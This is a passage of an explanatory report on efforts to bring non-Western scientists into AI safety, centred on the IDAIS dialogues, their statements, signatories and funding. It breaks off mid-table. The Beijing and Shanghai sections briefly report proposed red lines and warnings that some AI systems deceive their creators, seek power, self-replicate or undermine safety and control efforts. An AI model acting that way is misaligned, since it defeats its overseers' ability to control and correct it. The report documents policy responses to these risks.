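# Efforts to widen AI safety expertise beyond Western networks

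## Where AI safety expertise was concentrated, and how to judge attempts to widen it

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People in the field test models for dangerous abilities, try to work out what happens inside them, train them to behave as intended and draft rules for the companies that build them. Most of the work now concerns general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task and includes the models behind chatbots and agents. The field developed in a small set of universities, companies and charities, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. Since 2023, several bodies have tried to bring in scientists from other places. One invites people privately, another asks governments to nominate them, and another takes open applications. It is still unclear whether these efforts changed who shapes the field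 or mostly changed who attends.

Researchers disagree about which harms the term "AI safety" covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, begin with the simplest definition: a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They argue that this definition fits badly with how people and organisations in the field talk. The mismatch matters for anyone trying to enter the field. For example, a researcher in Nairobi who studied why a medical chatbot gave worse advice in Swahili than in English would be working on AI safety under the simple definition, but she might go to a workshop on loss of control (AI systems acting outside anyone's control, with no easy way to regain it) and find that nobody there agreed.

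### How a small community formed

The paper *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the AI safety community to three ideas: effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time; existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future; and AI safety itself. These ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. A newcomer in Lagos or Jakarta could take part, but had to know that the forums existed, write in English for readers who shared a good deal of background, and then probably move to where the jobs were. Members of the community went on to work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. A speaker at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) argued that their presence across these institutions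 secures them a continuing influence on the global debate about AI.

Researchers worried about existential risk also built much of their intellectual world outside academia. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, this freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps also lost them some of its strengths. Arguably, one of those strengths is reach, since universities exist nearly everywhere and journals at least claim to disregard where an author lives. AI development was moving out of universities in the same years. Less than a decade ago, a handful of graphics chips was enough to train a language model, yet the breakthrough behind GPT came from OpenAI, in 2018, rather than from a university lab. Researchers who wanted to study the strongest models increasingly had to work at, or close to, the few companies that owned them.

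The AI safety community is fairly closed even to researchers in the closest fields. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship between safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased decisions. More than 80% of collaborations were within one group, and those between the groups depended on a handful of people. In Latin America, according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, the mainstream conversation about AI concerns bias, lost jobs, surveillance and data extraction, while debate about existential risk is still young. Researchers who come from that mainstream conversation therefore start with few links to the safety community.

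### Papers, organisations and money

Counts of published research look less lopsided than this history would suggest, mainly because of China. The 2019–2024 figures below come from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, which counts English-language articles with at least one author at an organisation in the given country. The 2025 figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which counts papers on "responsible AI" at six leading conferences. That category is wider, covering privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety.

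| Country | AI safety articles, 2019–2024 (world share) | Highly cited articles, 2019–2024 (world share) | Responsible-AI conference papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 (21%) | 1,643 (30%) | 394 |
| China | 6,772 (12%) | 916 (16%) | 812 |
| Germany | 2,588 (5%) | 264 (5%) | 68 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 (4%) | 313 (6%) | 103 |
| India | 2,327 (4%) | 100 (2%) | not in top ten |
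| Canada | 1,486 (3%) | 209 (4%) | 54 |
| Australia | 1,186 (2%) | 230 (4%) | 84 |
| Japan | 931 (2%) | not in top ten | not in top ten |
| Singapore | not in top ten | 165 (3%) | 112 |
| South Korea | not in top ten | 99 (2%) | 57 |

About one in seven articles with an American author is highly cited, and the Chinese rate is almost the same. India's rate is about one in twenty-three, though its output grew almost sixteenfold over the period. No African or Latin American country appears in any of the three top-ten lists.

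China's lead in 2025 deserves some caution. A year earlier, Stanford HAI counted 788 papers from the United States and 322 from China. Its US count then halved while the total rose by 19%, which suggests that part of the swing comes from how papers were matched to countries. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's general lead in AI publishing. The United States still has the largest total for 2019–2025.

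Of the ten organisations with the most AI safety articles, seven are American, two are Chinese (Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences) and one is German. An earlier snapshot, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, had nine American organisations and Tsinghua in the top ten. Chinese scientists publish plenty of AI safety research, but they mostly lacked a place in the Western networks, meaning the linked universities, companies, charities and government bodies of North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand where the field began. Most of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, leaving China aside) also lacked a place in these networks and published little AI safety research.

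Funding is far more concentrated than publication. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of charitable funders with rough estimates of their giving, puts Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, at $409 million in 2025, roughly 70% of the list's total for that year, and about $1 billion in 2026. The next largest for 2026 are the OpenAI Foundation at $250 million, Longview Philanthropy at $200 million, and Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation at $100 million each. All five are based in North America or Europe. The list covers only charitable funding and leaves out company budgets and Chinese state funding.

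How these funders find people matters as much as where they are based. Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research rather than through applications, and Macroscopic does not reply to most proposals. A funder that searches for talent itself tends to look where it already knows people. Astralis is a partial exception because it funds safety work and international cooperation in Asia, including China. But it is run from Britain and Sweden, and it does not accept unsolicited requests either.

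Governments joined in later. Britain set up the first AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests AI models and studies their risks. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* gives its initial funding as £100 million. An international network of such institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists the initial members as the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Kenya was the only African member, and neither China nor any Latin American country was included.

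### The Bletchley Park summit and what followed

The British government hosted a conference at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the first large intergovernmental one on the risks of the most advanced AI. Its decision to invite China was contested at the time but proved important. China Daily reports that twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that recognised potentially catastrophic risks and promised to cooperate on research.

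Four initiatives have since done most of the work to widen the field. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in 2023, are invitation-only meetings of mostly Chinese and Western scientists. The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities for technical AI safety that participants drew up at conferences Singapore hosted in 2025 and 2026. The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the science on general-purpose AI risks, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The countries at Bletchley mandated the report, and Britain commissioned it. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Scientific Panel, in February 2026.

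### Why widen participation at all

The simplest argument for widening AI safety expertise is that a narrow group misses things. *Whose Safety?* (2026) analysed six years of published papers and found that AI safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers, and that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. A paper can protect people without naming them, since a better defence against misuse helps users in Accra as much as in Boston. But finding a fault that appears only in one language or community requires testing for it there. Brookings' *Re-envisioning AI safety through global majority perspectives* (2025) argues that studying risks and cultural settings specific to non-Western countries would improve the field's idea of safety. Research on AI bias doesn't fill the gap, because it is also geographically concentrated. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that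 the United States alone accounts for 48.7% of first-authored papers on AI bias, with South Asia, Africa and Latin America well behind.

Trust is a separate matter, because a finding can be correct and still persuade nobody. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, told China Daily that the original aim was "to build a shared evidence base" for governments that did not agree on the technical facts. A government seems more likely to accept unwelcome evidence if scientists it respects helped to assemble it, though this is hard to check. Stanford HAI concludes from the 2025 summit in France that agreement gets harder to secure as participation becomes more inclusive and substantive. More than 100 countries came to the summit and the agenda gave priority to the needs of the Global South, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.

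Attempts to widen expertise can also be judged by their fairness to the people who live with the results. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* describes the worry that the region will become a permanent consumer of models that foreigners build, partly from its data, in languages and value systems not its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, attributes many of the harms that threaten the Global South to unequal power rather than geography as such, and notes that marginalised communities in Europe and North America may suffer the same harms. If so, nationality is a fairly crude proxy for being affected, since a wealthy engineer in São Paulo may have less at stake than a welfare claimant in Rotterdam.

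The most strategic reason to widen AI safety expertise is cooperation between the countries that build AI. In March 2026 the best American model led its Chinese rivals by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), so a safety measure that binds just one country's companies covers only part of the danger. There is some basis for cooperation in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes more concrete discussion there of catastrophic risks and international coordination, as well as the launch in February 2025 of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which calls itself China's counterpart to the safety institutes.

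These arguments are reasons to include different people. A meeting of twenty Chinese and American professors could do a lot for cooperation but almost nothing for the Nairobi researcher. A panel with members from every continent might be fairer and better informed but still have no influence on the companies that train the models. Asking whether a body is "inclusive" therefore makes little sense without saying what the inclusion is for.

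### Representation and the ladder of participation

Political theorists have long studied the difference between being present and having an effect. The usual starting point is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which distinguishes four views of representation, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. Descriptive representation means that the representative looks like the people represented, or shares their interests or experiences. Substantive representation concerns what the representative does, judged by whether the results serve those people's interests. Formalistic representation concerns how the representative came to hold the post (authorization) and whether constituents can punish them or get answers from them (accountability). Symbolic representation depends on whether the people represented accept the representative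 as standing for them.

Descriptive and substantive representation can each occur without the other. A report might list an expert from Kenya but include none of their comments. Another might have an all-British writing team that reads the research on Swahili chatbots closely and gives it a chapter.

Bodies that recruit scientists advertise their breadth. The abstract of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, describes the report's contributors as "representing diverse perspectives and disciplines". It is reasonable to ask in which of Pitkin's senses such a claim is true, even though most scientists would object, fairly, that as individuals they represent nobody and speak only for the evidence. The idea of accountability also needs a little adjusting, since nobody can vote a scientist off a report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jane Mansbridge, who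 separates accountability as punishment from accountability as "giving an account". Writers can provide the second kind by publishing which objections they rejected and why.

Sherry Arnstein had advised the US housing department on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and had seen a lot of participation that changed nothing. Her paper *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) sorts participation into eight rungs, according to how much power participants have over the result. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials set out to educate or "cure" the people they invite, which she did not count as participation. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because people may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Real power begins at the sixth rung, partnership, where the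 two sides negotiate and neither can change the rules alone. The top two rungs are delegated power and citizen control.

Put together, Pitkin and Arnstein yield six questions to ask of any body that says it has widened participation.

1. Who is present? This is descriptive representation, and it is the only one of the six that a list of names can settle.
2. Who chose them? Pitkin's authorization is at issue here. Arnstein described boards on which officials had placed a few hand-picked "worthy" poor, who answered to no constituency and were easily outvoted. Letting governments choose is not an obvious cure. In Africa, by Stanford HAI's account, groups outside government work on protecting local languages and cultures in AI in 39% of countries, while only 7% have government programmes, so a ministry could easily overlook the people who know most.
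3. Who set the questions? Survey after survey in Arnstein's day found that poor mothers wanted small playgrounds above all. Most of them did not know that free health insurance was a possible answer.
4. Who wrote the text? Commenting on a draft is consultation. Whoever holds the pen decides what the comments are about.
5. Who had the last word? The line between placation and partnership runs here, between people who may advise and people who can refuse.
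6. What changed afterwards? This is the substantive test: whether a finding, a budget, a rule or a research agenda came out differently because these people took part.

One of Arnstein's cases shows why a head count is not enough. Philadelphia wrote an application of more than 400 pages for Model Cities money and called a hurried meeting of community leaders to endorse it. The leaders protested, won a couple of weeks to review it, and returned with a new section on participation, which the city included word for word. The residents' organisation got only five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, but no plan could go to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated their differences. It also received more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for its own planners and technicians. On the first test alone this looks like a modest concession,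 but on the fourth and fifth it was a real transfer of power. Resources matter in AI safety too, because a scientist with no staff, travel budget or access to the strongest models can comment on a draft but will struggle to write one.

The sixth test can also give a different result from the others. In Denver, planners assumed that residents whom local shopkeepers overcharged needed lessons in shopping. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners dropped the lessons in favour of new credit institutions. The residents changed the plan even though the planners had only consulted them, which is the fourth rung.

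Arnstein's ladder was designed for American cities and fits international science imperfectly. She wrote about powerless people facing powerful ones, and a professor at Tsinghua is hardly powerless. She admitted that neither side is a single bloc and that a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs. A higher rung is also not always better. She took seriously the objection that community control conflicts with merit systems and professionalism, and that objection has more force when the question is, say, whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen, which should not be settled by counting delegations. For these reasons, the six tests work better as separate questions than as a score, and a body may do well on one and badly on another.

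### Counting people by institution

For the first test, this report counts each person under the country where their institution is based, regardless of nationality, and sorts the countries into four groups: Western countries and Israel; Japan, South Korea and Singapore; China; and all others, which are mostly in the Global South. Japan, South Korea and Singapore are grouped separately because they are rich, technically strong and already inside the safety institute network. Counting them with Kenya as "non-Western" would make almost any membership list look more diverse than it is. China is separate because it builds advanced AI on a scale that no other country outside the West matches. The institute network's ten founding members include six from the Western group, three from the Japan, South Korea and Singapore group, none from China and one from the remaining countries.

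The main argument for classifying people by their institution's home country is that institutions are easier to look up than passports. But a scientist who grew up and trained in India and now works at Berkeley counts as Western, though she may know more about Indian hospitals than anyone else in the group. Many people are in her position. Stanford HAI reports that the United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, even though the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. The rule also misclassifies local staff of foreign companies, so a Kenyan engineer in the Nairobi office of an American firm counts as American. Both errors make a body look more Western than its members' backgrounds are. A European who becomes a professor in Singapore or the Gulf counts as non-Western, which has the opposite effect.

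Some people hold posts in two countries, and others have no institution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists one contributor as "Independent", and a count by country would omit them unless other information links them to a country.

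## Private dialogues by invitation: the International Dialogues on AI Safety

The IDAIS meetings widen the field by having well-known scientists invite other well-known scientists to private discussions. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Two of them work in the West, Yoshua Bengio at the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. The other two, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

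Diplomats would call this a track-two dialogue: talks between unofficial but well-connected people from countries whose governments find it hard to talk. Although the participants can't commit their countries to anything, they can find out privately where the two sides agree, sign their names to those points, and take them to people with the power to act.

### One meeting, step by step

The Beijing meeting of March 2024 is a good example because its organisers described it in some detail. FAR.AI, an American AI safety research non-profit, ran the series at first, and from 2024 did so through a project called the Safe AI Forum. The Forum's local partner in Beijing was the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute whose founding chairman had already signed the Oxford statement. In their accounts, the organisers name conveners, hosts and signatories but mention no selection criteria,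 outside nominating body or way to apply.

On the first day the participants presented research plans, compared ideas for regulation and agreed on a joint statement, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reports 24 signatories. Since the group agreed so quickly and worked in two languages, someone presumably brought a draft, but the accounts don't say who.

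On the second day, the scientists took the statement to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.ai. FAR.AI reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but organisers rarely report a poor reception, and FAR.AI's account doesn't mention any official promising to act.

The later meetings followed roughly the same order. In Venice, policymakers joined on the second day to discuss how to put the proposals into practice, and in Shanghai the scientists again met senior Chinese officials and company executives, according to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Access to governments seems lopsided, though. Scientists from both sides spoke with Chinese officials at the two meetings in China, but the accounts mention no comparable session with senior American officials.

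Each statement appears in English and Chinese. For the London statement, Tsinghua University's Chinese-language page *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) labels the English text as the original and the Chinese as the official translation. The English ends with a warning that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, whereas the Chinese defines them as actors without government authorisation. These differences do not change any recommendation, but along with the labels they suggest that the Chinese signatories, at least in London, negotiated in their second language over a text that someone else then translated into Chinese.

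### What the five statements asked for

The Oxford signatories released their statement on 31 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they wanted governments to require registration of all models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres, track incidents and demand independent audits. They also called for red lines, meaning things AI systems must never do or capabilities nobody may build, but didn't specify what these should be. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy. The signatories also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety research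 in at least the same proportion.

The Beijing signatories supplied the missing list by proposing to prohibit AI systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. Silicon UK, a technology news site, quotes the rule that no system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Under this wording, a company could let a model help build its successor without breaking the rule, provided its staff approved and assisted with each step. The list spread further than any other IDAIS proposal, and Concordia AI was already citing the "five red lines" around the Seoul AI summit that year.

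In Venice, in September 2024, the participants turned to institutions. A line needs somebody to watch it, and the text of International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) sets out a system in some detail:

- National AI safety authorities would meet in a new international body and agree on emergency measures, such as model registration, incident reporting and "tripwires" that trigger a planned response. Countries could enforce the agreed standards by making access to their markets conditional on compliance.
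- Developers would have to show their own government that a model won't cross a red line. Below an "early-warning threshold" of capability, limited testing would be enough. Above it, the developer would submit a safety case, a worked argument with evidence that the design is safe, and the state could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or release.
- New funds would pay for research into verification, meaning ways for one state to check another's claims about its AI without seeing its secrets. Possible methods include audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips.

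The signatories also asked states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation separate from their wider competition over AI. This is probably the series' most useful idea for a researcher who needs a visa or a joint grant.

Two versions of the Venice text are in print, with different funding targets and safety cases. In the version above, research funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, and the safety case is a "quantitative analysis" that would convince the scientific community. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Nathan Gardels, reproduces a version in which the funding target is a third, as at Oxford, and the safety case is a transparent demonstration that the probability of harm is low. The texts don't show which version came first or who made the changes.

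The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 focused on deception by AI systems. Its signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked for mandatory safety evaluations, with monitoring before and after release, and for red lines that outsiders can verify, backed by an international body. They also called for research into systems that are safe by design.

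The London dialogue, held on 17–19 April 2026, dealt with attacks that people carry out with AI. The participants predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and said that some damage was now likely. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure and to build their own capacity to test models. They also wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds for delaying a release, and to fix them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". For biology, they called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and for tiered oversight modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. They said that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which cannot be recalled after release, should look into filtering the most dangerous biological knowledge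 out of the training data.

The Oxford statement already addressed concrete threats, but the group's attitude later changed towards capabilities it had wanted to forbid. In Beijing, the signatories proposed prohibiting systems that deceive their creators or conduct cyberattacks. Sixteen months later in Shanghai, they wrote that some systems already had the capability and propensity for something very close to such deception. In London, they wrote that some could carry out offensive cyber operations that used to take specialists weeks. The London text doesn't contain the phrase "red line". For the most capable cyber models, the signatories instead proposed identity checks for users and early access for defenders. One could read this as realism or as retreat, and I suspect most of the signatories would agree that it is partly both.

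The London meeting also shows that participants in such dialogues can agree most easily on threats their countries share. Terrorists and criminals threaten both the United States and China, so an American and a Chinese scientist can both sign a warning about them without criticising either government. The London recommendations do not address how states themselves use AI for hacking, which is a harder subject.

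### Who signed

The figures below count signatories by institution. The Oxford figures come from the Center for Human-Compatible AI's list, and the others come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety website.

| Meeting | Signatories | China | Japan, South Korea and Singapore | Western countries and Israel | All others | Had signed an earlier statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2023 | 19 | 4 (21%) | 0 | 15 | 0 | – |
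| Beijing 2024 | 24 | 13 (54%) | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 (46%) |
| Venice 2024 | 31 | 11 (35%) | 2 | 18 | 0 | 16 (52%) |
| Shanghai 2025 | 32 | 15 (47%) | 0 | 17 | 0 | 21 (66%) |

Of the four people listed without an institution, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, is counted under China, and Dan Baer, Benjamin Prud'homme and Maria Eitel are counted in the Western group. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names all four original conveners as signatories.

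Over the first four meetings, 58 people gave 106 signatures. Twenty-five of them work at institutions in China, 31 in the Western group and two in Singapore. None came from an institution in Africa, Latin America, South Asia, the Middle East, Japan or South Korea. The headline on IDAIS's Venice announcement, "Western and Chinese scientists", is more accurate than its description of its guests as scientists "from around the world".

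China's share of the signatures rose sharply and quickly. After Oxford, Chinese institutions always supplied at least a third of them, and in Beijing they supplied a majority. In Shanghai, Western signatories outnumbered those at Chinese institutions by 17 to 15, but four of the 17 were from the organisers. Three were staff of the Safe AI Forum and the fourth, Adam Gleave, sat on its board. Without them, signatories at Chinese institutions would have been the majority, by 15 to 13. The 25 Chinese participants across all the lists are still a narrow group, since six list posts at Tsinghua and every Chinese institution represented has its headquarters in Beijing or Shanghai. A safety researcher in Chengdu may have little more access to the dialogues than one in Nairobi.

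Returning guests have made up a larger share of the list each time, rising from 46% in Beijing to 66% in Shanghai. Only 11 of the 32 in Shanghai were new, and eight of those worked in China, so the series had almost stopped adding people on the Western side. Six people signed all four statements: Bengio, Russell, Yao, the law and AI scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two of the organisers, Gleave and Fynn Heide.

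These figures are based on signatures, which don't exactly match attendance. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, was a prominent attendee in Shanghai and his laboratory co-hosted the meeting, but his name isn't on the statement. Ya-Qin Zhang appears in a photograph from Venice but not on the Venice list. FAR.AI's page labels him and Dawn Song of Berkeley as Venice signatories, and counting both would make the Chinese share 12 of 33. But the same page labels Conor McGurk, a Safe AI Forum founder, as an Oxford signatory, and he isn't on the official Oxford list, so the official lists seem more reliable.

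### Who organises the meetings and who pays

FAR.AI organised the Oxford meeting with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI staff in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Heide and McGurk worked on that event and later founded the Safe AI Forum, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The Forum operated under FAR.AI's legal umbrella until it became a separate American charity. FAR.AI's *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced that the split was complete and that Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, had joined the new board in a personal capacity. The Forum's *Our mission* says it also researches AI governance, advises other non-profits and runs workshops.

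Heide is a China specialist. According to his biography on the Singapore Conference on AI's site, SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025), he studied Chinese AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and previously worked for three research organisations that follow Chinese policy. His background probably explains why the organisers knew whom to contact in Beijing, and it may also help explain why they contacted nobody in Delhi.

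Chinese institutions have helped host the dialogues. BAAI was the partner in Beijing, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, were the partners in Shanghai. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, hosted the Venice dialogue, and the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the one in London. However, the permanent staff and the traceable funding come from the Western side.

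| Funder | Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Safe AI Forum's work on AI policy, two grants | $1,167,513 |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Safe AI Forum, general support, 2024 | $580,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | IDAIS, 2024 | $500,000 |
| Packard Foundation | IDAIS, 2025 | $300,000 |
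| Packard Foundation | IDAIS, 2026 | $150,000 |

The first line comes from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the grants it recommends to Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The last two lines are from the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. The grants total about $2.7 million, 83% of it from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. Only $950,000 is explicitly for the dialogues, so the cost of the meetings is hard to work out.

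FAR.AI states that the Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. That removes one obvious conflict of interest but leaves the dialogues dependent on the few donors who fund most Western AI safety work. Tallinn also funds organisations that several Western signatories lead or founded. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $4 million for a safety programme at Mila, the institute Bengio founded; about $2.4 million for the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, signed in Shanghai; and $280,000 for the Cambridge programme of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also signed in Shanghai. In 2025 it recommended $311,000 for the Oxford initiative that later co-hosted the London dialogue. There is no sign that Tallinn chose guests or edited statements, but part of the Western delegation had a funder in common before anyone sent an invitation.

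### The case for meeting in private

Supporters of IDAIS often cite a Cold War precedent. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet about nuclear weapons, and about thirty met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. The conferences that followed won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, and Gardels credits them with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He argues that "the most ambitious and least cautious" now control AI, and that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have the moral authority to correct this.

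Gardels is not a neutral judge, since he co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice dialogue, and the comparison has weak points. In the Cold War, the governments that signed the treaties also owned the weapons, but companies build the strongest AI systems, so persuading ministers is not enough. Calling the participants "disinterested" is also questionable, because the Beijing signatories included the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research, and a researcher from Anthropic signed in both Venice and Shanghai.

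The presence of company employees is arguably a reason to keep the dialogues private. In Shanghai the signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Two such people might compare notes over dinner on how their models misbehave, but would be unlikely to do so on a stage with journalists present. A professor who wants to try out a concession before knowing whether anyone at home will support it would also be more likely to do so in private. Outsiders can't check how candid these conversations are, because the participants would stop being candid if outsiders could check.

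Trust takes time to build, which helps justify inviting the same people back. When Heide led a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua in March 2026, a month before the London meeting, the two had already signed four statements together. A new guest list each year would be fairer to newcomers, but participants would have to get to know one another from scratch each time.

Private contact is also more useful when official contact is thin. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the official situation in 2026. At the United Nations dialogue on AI that year, the United States took part only at working level, through a White House adviser whose remarks stressed adoption and economic growth. The IDAIS scientists, by contrast, had already met senior Chinese officials twice. When a Chinese and a Western scientist sign the same claim about existential risk,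 each government also has some reason to doubt that the other side invented it. This holds only if the Chinese signatories are free to refuse, which is a separate and difficult question.

### The case against

The organisers of a closed meeting produce consensus partly by choosing who attends. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same line of research. Hinton and Bengio have signed IDAIS statements, but LeCun signed none of the first four. He has argued that recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risk, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). An official who reads that leading scientists from East and West agree would therefore learn more about the participants' views than about opinion across the field.

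An open letter only partly fixes this. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. That is much broader than the first four IDAIS lists, which cover institutions in nine countries, though 400 names will cover more countries than 58 under almost any selection method. LeCun didn't sign the letter either, since people who disagree with a letter don't sign it. A scientist in, say, Dhaka who signs a finished letter also has less influence over its wording than Yao has over an IDAIS statement, because Yao can argue about a sentence and withhold his name if he loses.

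The organisers of an invitation-only dialogue also choose its subject. IDAIS has kept to extreme risks from advanced AI, while other eminent groups have chosen different priorities. In The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of government count commercial AI in weapons, mass surveillance and data centres that drain water from dry regions among the urgent problems. The Chinese version of the declaration calls for a more inclusive global dialogue and a broader idea of AI safety. The United Nations dialogue collected over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Brookings, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, and most other groups ranked safety first. That result partly supports IDAIS's priorities, but it took an open consultation to establish it.

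The absence of the Global South is hard to defend. A Chinese-Western meeting is the right format for cooperation between the countries that build the strongest AI, and each extra delegation would make frank talk harder, but the signatories don't limit themselves to advising the United States and China. In Venice they proposed an international body whose members could shut non-compliant developers out of their markets, and in London they urged governments to pay particular attention to regions with weak biosecurity. Yet at the first four meetings, no institution in Africa, South Asia or Latin America supplied a signatory who could say what such a region needs. Shortage of space doesn't explain this, because four of the 31 Venice signatures belong to the Safe AI Forum's own staff.

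The same people also take part in related efforts. Gleave, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Tang Jie of Zhipu, all IDAIS signatories, are among the first names on the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, and Heide contributed to the Singapore conference. A government that treats each statement as separate evidence of scientific opinion will count some of these people two or three times.

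The organisers publish only what everyone accepted, so outsiders can't tell whether Chinese or Western participants got a paragraph removed, or whether Zhou Bowen had a reason not to sign. Participants need some of this secrecy to speak candidly, but probably not all of it. The organisers could list the points of disagreement without names, so that a reader in Brasília or Jakarta would at least know which questions were still open.

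## Whether Chinese participants speak as independent experts

A signature alone can't show whether a Chinese scientist agreed with a joint warning or was free not to sign it. But there is a fair amount of indirect evidence, such as who employs these scientists, what they said before they were invited abroad, what they tell Chinese audiences, and whether they ever depart from their government's priorities.

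### The people and institutions that recur

Five people appear repeatedly in the international meetings and reports. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) profiles four of them, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. The fifth is Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the IDAIS conveners.

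| Person | Main post | Tie to government or industry |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Head of Tsinghua's College of AI | Received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping; his undergraduate programme supplies leading AI start-ups |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Chair professor at Tsinghua | Former president of Baidu |
| Xue Lan | Head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet; chaired an advisory body for the science ministry |
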